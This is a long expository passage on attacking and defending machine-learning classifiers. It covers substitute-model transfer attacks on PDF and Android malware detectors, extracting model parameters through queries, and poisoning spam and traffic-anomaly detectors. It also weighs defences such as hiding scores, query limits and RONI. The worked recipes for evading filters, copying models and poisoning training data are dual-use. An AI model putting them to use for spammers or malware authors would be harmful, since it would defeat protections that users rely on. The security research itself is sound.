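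The least informed attacker got the median score down to 34%, and the best informed got it down to 28%. Keeping PDFrate's parameters, training data and algorithm secret therefore kept the median score about six percentage points higher. The attacker did slightly worse when he knew the algorithm, because the study had him copy the random forest and so give up the gradient attack. A real attacker who knew the algorithm could still have trained a support vector machine and used the gradient attack. With mimicry alone, the median was 42% for an attacker who knew only the features, 37% if he also knew the algorithm, and 28% if he had the training data as well.

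*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), which reviews attacks on PDF malware detectors, also advises attackers to optimise against a substitute model with a smoother score, then test the result on the real target. It adds that the general nature of the training data is obvious.

PDFrate's users set their own threshold, which determines whether a file with a score of 34% gets through. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every attack except mimicry by the least informed attacker. An operator could lower the threshold but would then flag more harmless files. Šrndić and Laskov checked all possible thresholds and found that detection had dropped dramatically wherever the false alarm rate was below 0.5%.

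The substitutes were far from perfect copies. The gradient attack moved every file well across the substitute's boundary, so it would probably have succeeded completely if PDFrate had used that support vector machine. Against PDFrate's random forest, it only lowered the scores. The least informed attacker's substitute was 99.5% accurate on his own files but only 61% on PDFrate's training files. At a 39% error rate, the disagreement bound guarantees almost nothing about those files, yet the attack still lowered the median score to 34%. A substitute can evidently help an attacker choose which changes to make even if it classifies the target's data poorly.

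Secret training data made it harder for the attacker to predict how well he would do. When he trained a random forest on his own files, it gave his altered files a median score of about 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. When he used PDFrate's training files, his model gave 29% and PDFrate gave 28%. This uncertainty might deter an attacker who gets only one attempt or who would face serious consequences if caught.

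Šrndić and Laskov saw no way to protect hand-picked features like PDFrate's except to hide the "critical mass" of knowledge about them, which is hard to reconcile with Kerckhoffs's principle. Their experiment does not show how much hiding would be enough, because the attack worked even though a third of the features were secret, and they did not test an attacker who knew none of them. The attackers in the other experiments described here also knew the features. This assumption matters little for images, where the features are the pixels, but it matters for malware, where designers can measure many different things. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about secret parameters than about secret features.

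### Drebin with a separate half of the data

The attackers on Drebin, the Android malware detector, had far more data than those in the first PDF study. Demontis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random and used half to train the detector and half to train the attacker's substitute. They repeated this ten times and tested on the remaining apps. An attacker with perfect knowledge needed to change only two features to lower the detection rate to 60%, at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless apps by mistake.

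They also trained a hardened version that could not give any feature a very large weight, so that an attacker would have to change many features. The largest weight averaged 0.5 in this version, compared with about 2.5 in the ordinary version, where a single change could lower the score by that much. An attacker had to change 15 features to reduce the hardened version's detection rate to 60%. The hardening helped against attackers with either perfect or limited knowledge.

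The improvement therefore does not depend on secrecy, but Demontis and colleagues still considered the hardened detector's performance unsatisfactory against both kinds of attacker. Mimicry attacks did less damage for the same number of changes. But after many changes, mimicry gave malicious apps almost the same Drebin features as harmless ones, and no choice of parameters, secret or public, can separate apps that have the same features.

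### What makes an attack transfer

The experiments on PDF files and Android apps show that attacks can transfer but don't explain why. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives an approximate formula for how much damage a transferred attack does.

They measure damage by the loss, a number that grows as the hidden classifier's answer gets further from the correct one. Write ∇ℓ for the gradient of the hidden classifier's loss at the original input and ∇ℓ̂ for the gradient of the substitute's loss. An attacker who may move the input a distance ε does best to move it along ∇ℓ. He doesn't know ∇ℓ, so he moves along ∇ℓ̂. If the loss changes at a roughly constant rate over that distance, the attack raises the hidden classifier's loss by about

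Δℓ ≈ ε · |∇ℓ| · cos θ,

where |∇ℓ| is the length of the hidden classifier's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. With perfect knowledge θ is zero and its cosine is 1, so the attacker gets the full effect. Otherwise, the cosine is the fraction of the full effect that he keeps.

In the two-feature example, the hidden filter's weights are 2 and −1, and the substitute's are 3 and −2. Suppose the spammer can now change both counts, even by fractions of a word. For each unit of distance, the best possible change lowers the hidden score by √5, or about 2.24. The change that works best against the substitute lowers the hidden score by (2 × 3 + 1 × 2)/√13, or about 2.22, so he keeps 99% of the effect. A much worse substitute, with weights of 1 and −3, would still give him 71%. A rough copy can therefore be good enough, because the attacker needs only an approximate direction. In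 the earlier example, he failed with five extra office words because he needed to go further in the same direction.

The gradient's length, |∇ℓ|, depends only on the hidden classifier. If small changes to the input greatly change the classifier's score, any attacker with a reasonable idea of the gradient's direction can exploit that. A smoother classifier is harder to attack, even for someone who knows everything about it. Hardening Drebin worked similarly, by limiting how much any single change could move the score.

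The formula leaves out the difficulty of finding a good attack on the substitute. A complicated substitute fits accidental details of its training examples, so its loss has many small peaks. An attack may stop at a peak that the hidden classifier's loss doesn't have. A simpler substitute has a smoother loss that varies less from one training set to another, so Demontis and colleagues expected attacks made with it to transfer better.

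They tested these predictions on images of handwritten eights and nines. The hidden classifier had 5,900 training images, the substitute had a different 5,900, and the attacker never submitted a query. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each of six learning algorithms. Where they could apply the gradient attack directly, the simpler version was less vulnerable than its complex counterpart. Simpler substitutes also produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the images. The closer the substitute's gradient was in direction to the hidden classifier's, the closer the attack came to the damage done with perfect knowledge.

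### Where transfer falls short

Random forests show how much transfer depends on the changes the attacker can make. In the digit experiment, attacks prepared on most other classifiers fooled random forests with small changes. Demontis and colleagues found that one tree classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel's brightness was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack altered almost every pixel slightly, it was likely to change a decision like this in every tree.

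The same researchers found that random forests trained on the Drebin data were much more robust. The attacker could add at most 30 features to an app, and so few changes were unlikely to affect all of the trees. A defender therefore can't judge how robust random forests are in general from tests on images or Android apps alone.

Poisoning attacks can also transfer. The attacker designs harmful training examples against his substitute and plants them in the hidden classifier's training data. In tests on digits and faces, the best substitute was generally about as complex as the target, so a poisoning attacker gains more from knowing how the operator trained the classifier. Some attacks designed on a substitute did more damage than those designed on the target. This can happen because a gradient attack doesn't always find the best solution, and a smoother substitute can lead it to a better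 one. Random forests were fairly resistant to poisoning, as were neural networks when the attacker used a simple linear substitute.

Operators can also retrain the classifier, which would be like changing the key. In the Drebin paper, Demontis and colleagues suggest retraining often and collecting more varied data to stop attackers from learning enough about the detector. In the digit experiment, however, the hidden classifier and the substitute learned from different examples of the same kind, as an old and a new version of a spam filter would, and the attacks still transferred. A spammer's old substitute should therefore remain useful after an operator retrains on fresh but similar mail. Retraining may still stop a message that had barely crossed the old boundary, which gives spammers another reason to leave a margin.

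Collecting different kinds of data could help more, because the attacker's examples would then be less like the operator's. The gradient attack on PDFrate gives some idea of the benefit. It lowered the median score from 100% to 29% when the attacker had the real training data and to 34% when he had only files from other sources, a small improvement for the defender.

These measurements date from the 2010s and involve classifiers that are small by current standards, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against a commercial content filter in 2026, which may combine several models and features that outsiders don't know about. For a newer system, the formula for Δℓ suggests measuring how sharply the classifier reacts to small changes and how closely its gradient matches that of a substitute an outsider could train. The operator can measure both because he has the hidden classifier.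 The attacker can't measure either directly, but he can try several substitutes and prefer inputs that fool them all.

A substitute and a hidden classifier can both be accurate without having similar gradients, as the filters that relied on "prize" and "winner" showed. A designer could in principle build many classifiers that agree on ordinary inputs but have different weaknesses, and use a secret random number to choose among them. Ordinary training does not reliably produce such differences, because a substitute trained on similar data tends to learn the same regularities.

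## Recovering a classifier by querying it

An attacker who trains a substitute on his own data can't tell how closely it matches the hidden classifier unless he submits inputs to that classifier and records its answers. Each answer also gives him some information about the parameters, and with enough answers he may be able to work them out. Model extraction is the reconstruction of a classifier's parameters or behaviour from its answers. An operator can keep the parameter file secret, but the classifier still has to answer queries, and its answers depend on the parameters.

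### Exact scores: 101 queries

Many classifiers return a score along with the label. Logistic regression, a very common method for two classes, adds up weighted features as the four-word filter does, then turns the sum into a probability. With d features x₁ to x_d, weights w₁ to w_d and a constant β, the probability that a message is spam is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β)),

which rearranges to

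ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β.

The attacker chose the x's and can see p, so each query gives him a linear equation in which only the weights and β are unknown. With d = 100 there are 101 unknowns, so he can solve for all of them with 101 queries, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. With fewer queries, many different sets of weights would fit the answers.

The simplest choice is to submit a blank message first and then messages with one feature each. Suppose the blank message gets p = 0.119. Then ln(0.119/0.881) is about −2, so β = −2. If a message with only the word "prize" gets p = 0.731, the logarithm is about 1, so the weight of "prize" is 1 − (−2) = 3. After 99 more one-word messages, the attacker has the whole classifier. He can send all the queries in a single batch, because none depends on an earlier answer. The same 101 answers reveal the parameters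 whether the operator trained on 200 messages or ten million.

A few blocks of known text contain enough information to determine the key of a modern cipher, as two lines did for Shannon's scrambled alphabet, but nobody knows how to compute the key much faster than by trying every possible key. The parameters of a logistic regression model can be computed from its answers with school algebra.

### Labels alone: about 2,020 queries

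If the operator reports only "junk" or "inbox", the attacker can still find the decision boundary by binary search. He takes one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts, and submits the point halfway between them. If the classifier flags the midpoint, the boundary lies between the midpoint and the accepted input, so he halves that interval next. Twenty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a million.

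He steps a short distance from this boundary point into the accepted region. He then takes each feature in turn and finds how much it alone must change to bring him back to the boundary. If the first feature has to change by 1 and the second by 4, the first has four times the weight. He needs one search for the starting point and one for each of the 100 features, which makes 101 searches, or 2,020 queries at 20 per search. He needs a few more queries to learn which way to move each feature and when to give up on one that has no effect.

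An attacker can't learn the absolute size of the weights from labels, because doubling all the weights and β leaves every label unchanged. He doesn't need that size to evade the classifier, but the features must be ones he can change by small amounts. A spam filter that only checks whether a word is present has no intermediate values to test.

### How many queries evasion needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs if he only wants to evade a classifier without changing his input much. They called this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker has an ideal input, such as the advertisement that sells best, and a penalty for each change he makes to it. He knows one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts, and he can submit any others. He must find the accepted input with the lowest total penalty.

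A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable if some method always finds a minimum-cost input using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of a description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. When the exact minimum is too hard to find, Lowd and Meek accept an input whose cost is at most k times the minimum.

They proved two such results for linear classifiers. If the features are continuous and the cost of each change is proportional to its size, the attacker can find an input whose cost is as close to the minimum as he likes. He estimates the weights by line searches like those above, then changes only the feature with the most weight relative to its cost. If the features are binary and every change has the same cost, he can find an input whose cost is at most twice the minimum.

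The second result is surprising because Lowd and Meek also proved that full reconstruction is hard in the yes-or-no case. Even deciding whether a given feature ever affects a verdict is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, and most computer scientists think none exists. In the four-word filter, checking all sixteen inputs is enough to show that "invoice" never affects the verdict, but a filter with thousands of words has far too many inputs to check.

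The evasion method avoids the problem by never estimating a weight. Suppose a spammer wants to send the free-prize advertisement and knows that an e-mail containing "invoice" and "meeting" gets through. That e-mail differs from his advertisement in all four words. He reverses the differences one at a time, keeping each reversal that still gets the message through:

1. He puts "prize" back. The score is −1 and the message gets through, so he keeps the word.
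2. He puts "free" back. The score is 1 and the message goes to junk, so he disguises the word again.
3. He removes "invoice". The score is 0 and the message gets through, so he leaves it out.
4. He removes "meeting". The score is 3 and the message goes to junk, so he restores it.

His message now differs from the ideal advertisement in two ways: he has disguised "free" and added "meeting". He tries to replace both changes with a single different one, but disguising only "prize" gives a score of 2 and adding only "invoice" gives 4. He stops after six queries with two changes, the same number that the spammer who knew every weight made.

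Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this method on two filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, both of which add up weights. The filters were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and had almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer could use either 23,000 dictionary words or only the 1,000 most common ones, and made 1,000 attempts for each combination of filter and word list.

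| Filter | Words available | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

More than half of the results had a cost within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude attempts in which the spammer never found a first word that changed a verdict (16.3% of attempts against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). Ten thousand test e-mails are a lot for one advertisement, but Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and thought knowledge of spam could greatly reduce the number.

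### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to many classifiers with curved boundaries. The extension requires either the flagged inputs or the accepted inputs to form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Linear classifiers meet this requirement, and so does an intrusion detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

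Suppose the flagged set is convex and the cost is the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. With two features, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input. The attacker submits its four corners. If the classifier flags all four, it flags the whole diamond, because the flagged set is convex, so evasion must cost more than C. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evading input that costs C. Either result narrows the range for the minimum cost of evasion, and the attacker repeats the test with a new C. With more features, the shape still has two corners per feature.

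The number of rounds is

L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up,

where C⁻ and C⁺ are the upper and lower limits he starts from and ε is the excess cost he will tolerate. If the limits differ by a factor of 1,000 and he will accept 10% above the minimum, L is 7. For 100 features he then needs at most 2 × 100 × 7 = 1,400 queries. For a linear classifier he may need only half as many, because the accepted input he already knows shows which way to change each feature.

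A refined version of the method needs on the order of L + √L·D queries, compared with L·D for Lowd and Meek's reconstruction of a linear classifier. With L = 7 this is a modest saving. The saving is much larger for curved boundaries, because the number of queries needed to reconstruct a convex boundary in general grows exponentially with the number of features. An attacker can therefore evade some classifiers that would take too many queries to copy.

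A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. When the accepted set is the convex one, the method of Nelson and colleagues needs about D⁵ queries for D features, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is ten billion for 100 features. When the flagged set is convex, evasion can take exponentially many queries if the attacker measures changes to an input by straight-line distance instead of by the sum of the changes to its features.

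All of these theorems assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of their values, and that the classifier doesn't change during the attack. Nelson and colleagues also assume that he knows which family the classifier belongs to. Real inputs often don't allow every combination of values. The attackers of PDFrate, for example, found that changing one feature of a file altered others.

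### Copying models from online services

By 2016, several companies let customers upload data, train a model on it and charge others for its predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on two of these services and tried to copy them through the ordinary query interface. Each copy in the table gave the same answer as its target on every input they tested.

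| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Personal incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The digit model had 64 features and ten classes, so it had 10 × 65 = 650 parameters, and the attack used one query for each. At Amazon's prices, the attack cost seven cents.

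A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and has no weights to solve for. But different end points of the tree usually give different scores, so an attacker can tell from the score which end point an input has reached. Tramèr and colleagues found where the tree divided its inputs by changing one feature at a time and watching for the score to jump.

Queries also revealed parts of the design. Amazon's documentation did not fully explain how the service turned raw data into features, so the researchers guessed at the method, extracted a model under each guess, and kept the guess that produced a matching copy. Amazon also sorted numerical values into ranges whose boundaries depend on the training data, and the researchers found those boundaries too. An operator who keeps the algorithm and features secret therefore can't assume that an attacker needs to know them in advance.

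Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, made only an approximate copy of a classifier. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a service that trained a neural network on them and then returned only labels. They wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind label them, and trained a substitute on the results. To get more training data, they changed the pixels of each image slightly in the direction that most affected the substitute's answer, submitted the new images, and retrained. Six rounds of doubling brought the total to 6,400 images.

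This substitute recognised only 67% of the standard test digits, but MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the images that the researchers altered to fool it. When they started from 150 standard test images instead, the substitute's accuracy rose to 81.20% and the misclassification rate to 84.24%. People could still read the altered digits. Substitutes trained on queries of random noise learned nothing useful. Similar attacks on models at Amazon and Google had success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

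In both studies, the researchers trained the target models themselves on standard data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in the earlier attack was meant for customers' own data, whereas Google trained its ready-made Cloud Vision classifier on large amounts of its own data. The experiments therefore show that a query interface can reveal the model behind it, but they provide less evidence about how much effort an outsider would need to copy a large commercial classifier whose inputs the outsider understands poorly.

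### Neural networks treated as ciphers

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) called model extraction "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise" in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Their attacker is like a codebreaker who can have any text enciphered and wants to find the key.

They attacked networks built from ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, but otherwise outputs zero. A network with one layer of h such neurons computes

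f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_h·max(0, w_h·x + b_h) + c.

The slope of f is constant as long as no neuron switches on or off. When neuron j switches on, the slope changes by a_j·w_j. The attacker moves along a line until he finds a kink, where the slope changes, then measures the slope on both sides and subtracts. For example, if a network with two inputs has slopes of (1, 4) before the kink and (3, 1) after it, the difference is (2, −3), so the neuron's two weights are in the ratio 2 to −3. In a deeper network, he recovers one layer and then uses it to recover the next.

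An attacker can't recover the exact list of parameters, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines the goal as an equivalent network, which gives the same output for every input and so is as useful for evasion as the original.

Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. However, the attack's computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced an attack that takes only polynomial time. Its new techniques took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer when applied to an image classifier with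 eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

Both attacks need numerical outputs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first attack to recover an equivalent ReLU network from labels alone. In tests on networks of up to 100,000 parameters, it took several hours on a single processor core. How the difficulty grows with network size is in dispute, as the title of *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) suggests. Other papers relax the assumption that the attacker knows the network's architecture, including *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and, for the convolutional networks common in image recognition, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026).

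According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the polynomial-time versions of these attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work only on fairly small or simple networks. They do not apply to the larger image networks in that study, which use 16-bit arithmetic. The largest network mentioned above has 1.2 million parameters, while many commercial models have billions. The operator of a very large classifier has little reason to fear exact extraction by these methods at present, but an attacker may still be able to fool the classifier using a rough copy, like the one made of MetaMind's network.

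Extraction is possible because a classifier, unlike a good cipher, treats similar inputs similarly. Changing one letter of a cipher's input gives an unrelated result, and an enemy who has chosen a million texts knows no more about the key than before. Binary search and slope measurements both exploit the classifier's regularity, which a designer can't remove because the classifier needs it to handle messages that were not in its training data.

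### Hiding and rounding the scores

The obvious countermeasure is to return only labels. Tramèr and colleagues measured its effect on several types of model. The table gives the average number of queries and, in the last column, how often the label-only copies agreed with their targets.

| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
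| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | about 99% |

Hiding the scores thus meant that extraction took 20 to 100 times as many queries. For the two-class models, the attacker trained a copy, submitted the inputs that the copy classified with the least confidence, and retrained it on the labels returned. Lowd and Meek's line searches gave a more exact copy but took about 2,050 queries on average, or 50 for each parameter. At that rate, copying a classifier with 100 features would take about 5,050 queries, compared with 2,020 by retraining.

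Some users need a classifier's scores. PDFrate's users, for example, chose their own thresholds, which they could not have done with labels alone. When users don't need scores, hiding them takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, and researchers have since copied a commercial e-mail filter using scores it exposed. Labels are much harder to hide, because anyone who submits text to a content filter usually finds out whether the filter blocked it.

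Rounding the probabilities did little to protect logistic regression models. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked far better than attacks that used only labels. In the example with "prize", rounding to two places turns 0.119 and 0.731 into 0.12 and 0.73, and the attacker calculates a weight of 2.99 instead of 3. Rounding causes larger errors near 0 and 1, where 0.998 becomes 1.00 and the logarithm of the odds is infinite, so the attacker does better to choose messages with probabilities near the middle.

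Decision trees responded differently. Rounding scores to three or four decimal places severely hampered the attack on most of the trees that predicted classes, because different leaves then shared a score and the attacker could no longer tell them apart. Rounding did not weaken the attack on two of the trees until the scores had only two decimal places.

Defenders have also tried to make the network itself harder to extract. Kurian and Aysu proposed Train to Defend as the first defence against cryptanalytic extraction, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack on it.

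### Limiting and watching the queries

An operator can also limit how many queries each user may make. Suppose a mail provider allows each account 100 test messages a day. A spammer who sees exact scores needs 101 queries, which take two days. If he sees only labels, he needs 2,020 queries, which take 21 days with one account or one day with 21 accounts. The 3 million queries that Carlini and colleagues used would take one account more than 80 years. A limit therefore works best when scores are hidden, and it works only if opening more accounts is difficult or expensive. Charging for queries is a weak deterrent by itself, since 3 million queries at Amazon's 2016 rate of $0.0001 each would have cost about $300.

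Limiting queries may do little to stop a spammer who already knows roughly which words matter to a filter. Nelson and colleagues proved that when the set of flagged inputs is convex, no method can guarantee near-optimal evasion with fewer queries than there are features. For a filter with 290,000 features, that many queries would take almost eight years at 100 a day. But this bound describes the worst case for an attacker who knows nothing about the weights. A spammer who has trained a substitute on his own mail knows more than that, and may need only a few queries to check that his message gets through.

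Attackers can also use fewer queries. The image-doubling method of Papernot and colleagues needs n·2^ρ queries for n starting images and ρ rounds. They reduced this to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) by doubling for only the first σ rounds and then adding a fixed number κ of randomly selected images per round. With 100 images and six rounds, doubling every round takes 6,400 queries. Doubling for three rounds and then adding 400 images per round takes 800 + 1,200 = 2,000. Papernot and colleagues report that the reduction in queries did not significantly reduce the substitute's accuracy.

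Slowing an attacker down also gives the operator time to retrain the classifier. Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against a filter that changes. After retraining, the weights a spammer had recovered would no longer be exact, but they should still be useful, as an old substitute classifier is.

Finally, the operator can look for queries that no ordinary user would make, such as one-word e-mails or the long runs of nearly identical inputs that binary search produces. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer, because it searches outwards from the message he wants to send. They deliberately ignored this since they were studying the best possible attack, not the stealthiest.

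How much such monitoring helps is uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect of hiding and rounding scores but did not test query limits or detection. Mathematically, the benefit seems to depend on what the classifier returns. With exact scores, the 101 queries can be ordinary e-mails, as long as their word combinations give 101 independent equations, and a detector that examines messages one by one would find nothing wrong with them. With labels alone, an efficient attacker has to concentrate on inputs close to the boundary, which gives the operator a pattern to look for. The attacker can spread these queries over many accounts or mix them with normal mail, but both take time and money.

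## Keeping the training data secret

Queries can reveal a classifier's parameters, but the e-mails or files it learned from can stay on the operator's computers. The Berkeley researchers thought an operator had a better chance of protecting this data than of protecting the algorithm or the features. Keeping the data secret protects the classifier only if attackers need to see the data, cannot tamper with it, and cannot infer it from the trained model.

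An attacker who wants to evade a classifier can usually use similar data of his own, as the attackers of PDFrate did. An attacker who wants to poison it, by changing what it learns, has to add to the training data but doesn't have to read it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers usually cannot access an existing training database but may be able to supply new data. Malware detectors, for instance, often learn from files that arrive through public repositories and honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks.

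### How SpamBayes scores a word

Nelson and colleagues studied an organisation that retrains the spam filter SpamBayes regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its users receive. They let the attacker write the body of an e-mail but not its headers, and they assumed that the organisation would always label the attacker's e-mails as spam. These e-mails therefore can't train the filter to accept his advertisements, but they can train it to classify legitimate mail as spam. If enough legitimate mail goes to the junk folder, users will switch the filter off and see the advertisements. The attacker may instead be a company bidding for a contract that wants the filter to block a competitor's bid.

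SpamBayes first gives each word w a raw score,

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w)),

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate e-mails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word. If there is as much spam as legitimate mail, P(w) is simply the fraction of the e-mails containing w that are spam. Since this fraction is unreliable for a word that has appeared only once or twice, SpamBayes pulls it towards a default value x:

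f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training e-mails that contain the word, and s sets the weight of the default. To judge a message, SpamBayes uses up to 150 words from it, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores using Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent statistical tests, into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

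Suppose the organisation has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate e-mails, with x = 0.5 and s = 1, and the attacker sends 100 e-mails that each contain both words in this table.

| Word | Legitimate e-mails containing it | Spam containing it before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| gasket | 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The attack hardly changes the score of "meeting", because the word appears in a thousand legitimate e-mails. "Gasket" appears in only five, so its score rises sharply. If the only significant words in a message are "meeting" and three words as rare as "gasket", the message's score rises from about 0.01 to 0.92, and the filter sends it to junk.

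Huang and colleagues explain that word frequencies have a long tail, so an e-mail is quite likely to contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear. An attacker who can poison all the rare words doesn't need to know which ones will appear.

### Poisoning with a dictionary

In SpamBayes, the words in an attack e-mail do not affect each other's scores, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Nelson and colleagues therefore conclude that the attacker should include as many words as he can. An attacker who knows only that his victim writes in English can include all the words in an English dictionary.

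They tested the attack on a public collection of e-mail, using 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. One version used a dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The Usenet list was shorter but did considerably more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack e-mails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

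The attacker sends much more text than the figure of 1% suggests. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An operator who looked at the length of incoming e-mails would notice, although Nelson and colleagues think the number of messages is easier to see. An attacker who knew more about the victim's vocabulary could leave out the words that nobody there uses. Keeping the mail secret therefore forces the attacker to send more text but doesn't prevent the attack.

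Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new e-mail before the filter learns from it. The operator trains one small filter with the e-mail and another without it, then compares their mistakes on labelled messages. In the tests, RONI caught every dictionary e-mail and rejected no ordinary spam. On a test set of 50 messages, each dictionary e-mail reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. RONI works because a dictionary attack harms almost all mail, including mail the operator already has, and it doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker.

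Screening of this kind does not stop every attack. *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) presents three attacks that get past a broad range of common defences for removing anomalous examples before training.

### Guessing part of one e-mail

In a focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block a particular e-mail that the victim has not yet received. A contractor who expects a rival to submit a bid might send spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. He may also know the template that bids follow.

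Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 20 legitimate e-mails as targets and a filter with 5,000 training messages. The attacker guessed each word of a target with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent 100 e-mails, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. With 300 e-mails, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

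Partial guesses work because a word's score typically rises a lot if the attacker includes it and falls only slightly if he leaves it out. A wrong guess therefore does little to weaken the attack.

A focused attack depends more on secret information than a dictionary attack does, but that information is about a future e-mail, not the training data. The operator may be unable to keep it secret, since the rival's staff and products are probably listed on the rival's website. RONI could not distinguish focused attack e-mails from ordinary spam, because the attack e-mails do not visibly worsen the filtering of mail that the operator already has.

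### An attacker who can see one network link

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) measured more directly how much knowing the data helps a poisoner. It studied a detector of unusual traffic surges in Abilene, a backbone network connecting 12 sites. A surge may be part of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. The poisoner wants to send such a flood along one route through the network without setting off an alarm.

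The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Every five minutes, the network records the traffic on 54 links, giving a point in a 54-dimensional space. Four directions account for most of the variation in a normal week. The detector treats movement along these four directions as normal and raises an alarm when a point lies too far from them.

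PCA treats highly variable traffic as normal, which the attacker can exploit. While the detector gathers its week of training data, he adds useless traffic, called chaff, along the route he plans to use. If he makes the traffic there vary enough, the directions that PCA treats as normal shift towards that route. The following week, the detector treats much of the flood as normal variation.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers:

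- The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times.
- The locally informed attacker sees the current traffic on the one link where he adds chaff. He adds it only when traffic is above a threshold, usually the average, and adds more the further above it is. This increases the variation more than adding the same amount at random.
- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere.

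Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When chaff raised average traffic by 10%, the locally informed attacker got 28% of floods through and the globally informed attacker got 38%. The uninformed attacker did worse than both.

The globally informed attacker had more control as well as more knowledge, but his best strategy was to add chaff only along the route he meant to attack, as the locally informed attacker did. The difference between 28% and 38% therefore comes mostly from knowing about the rest of the network. An attacker who saw one link out of 54 got about 70% of the increase that complete knowledge would have given him.

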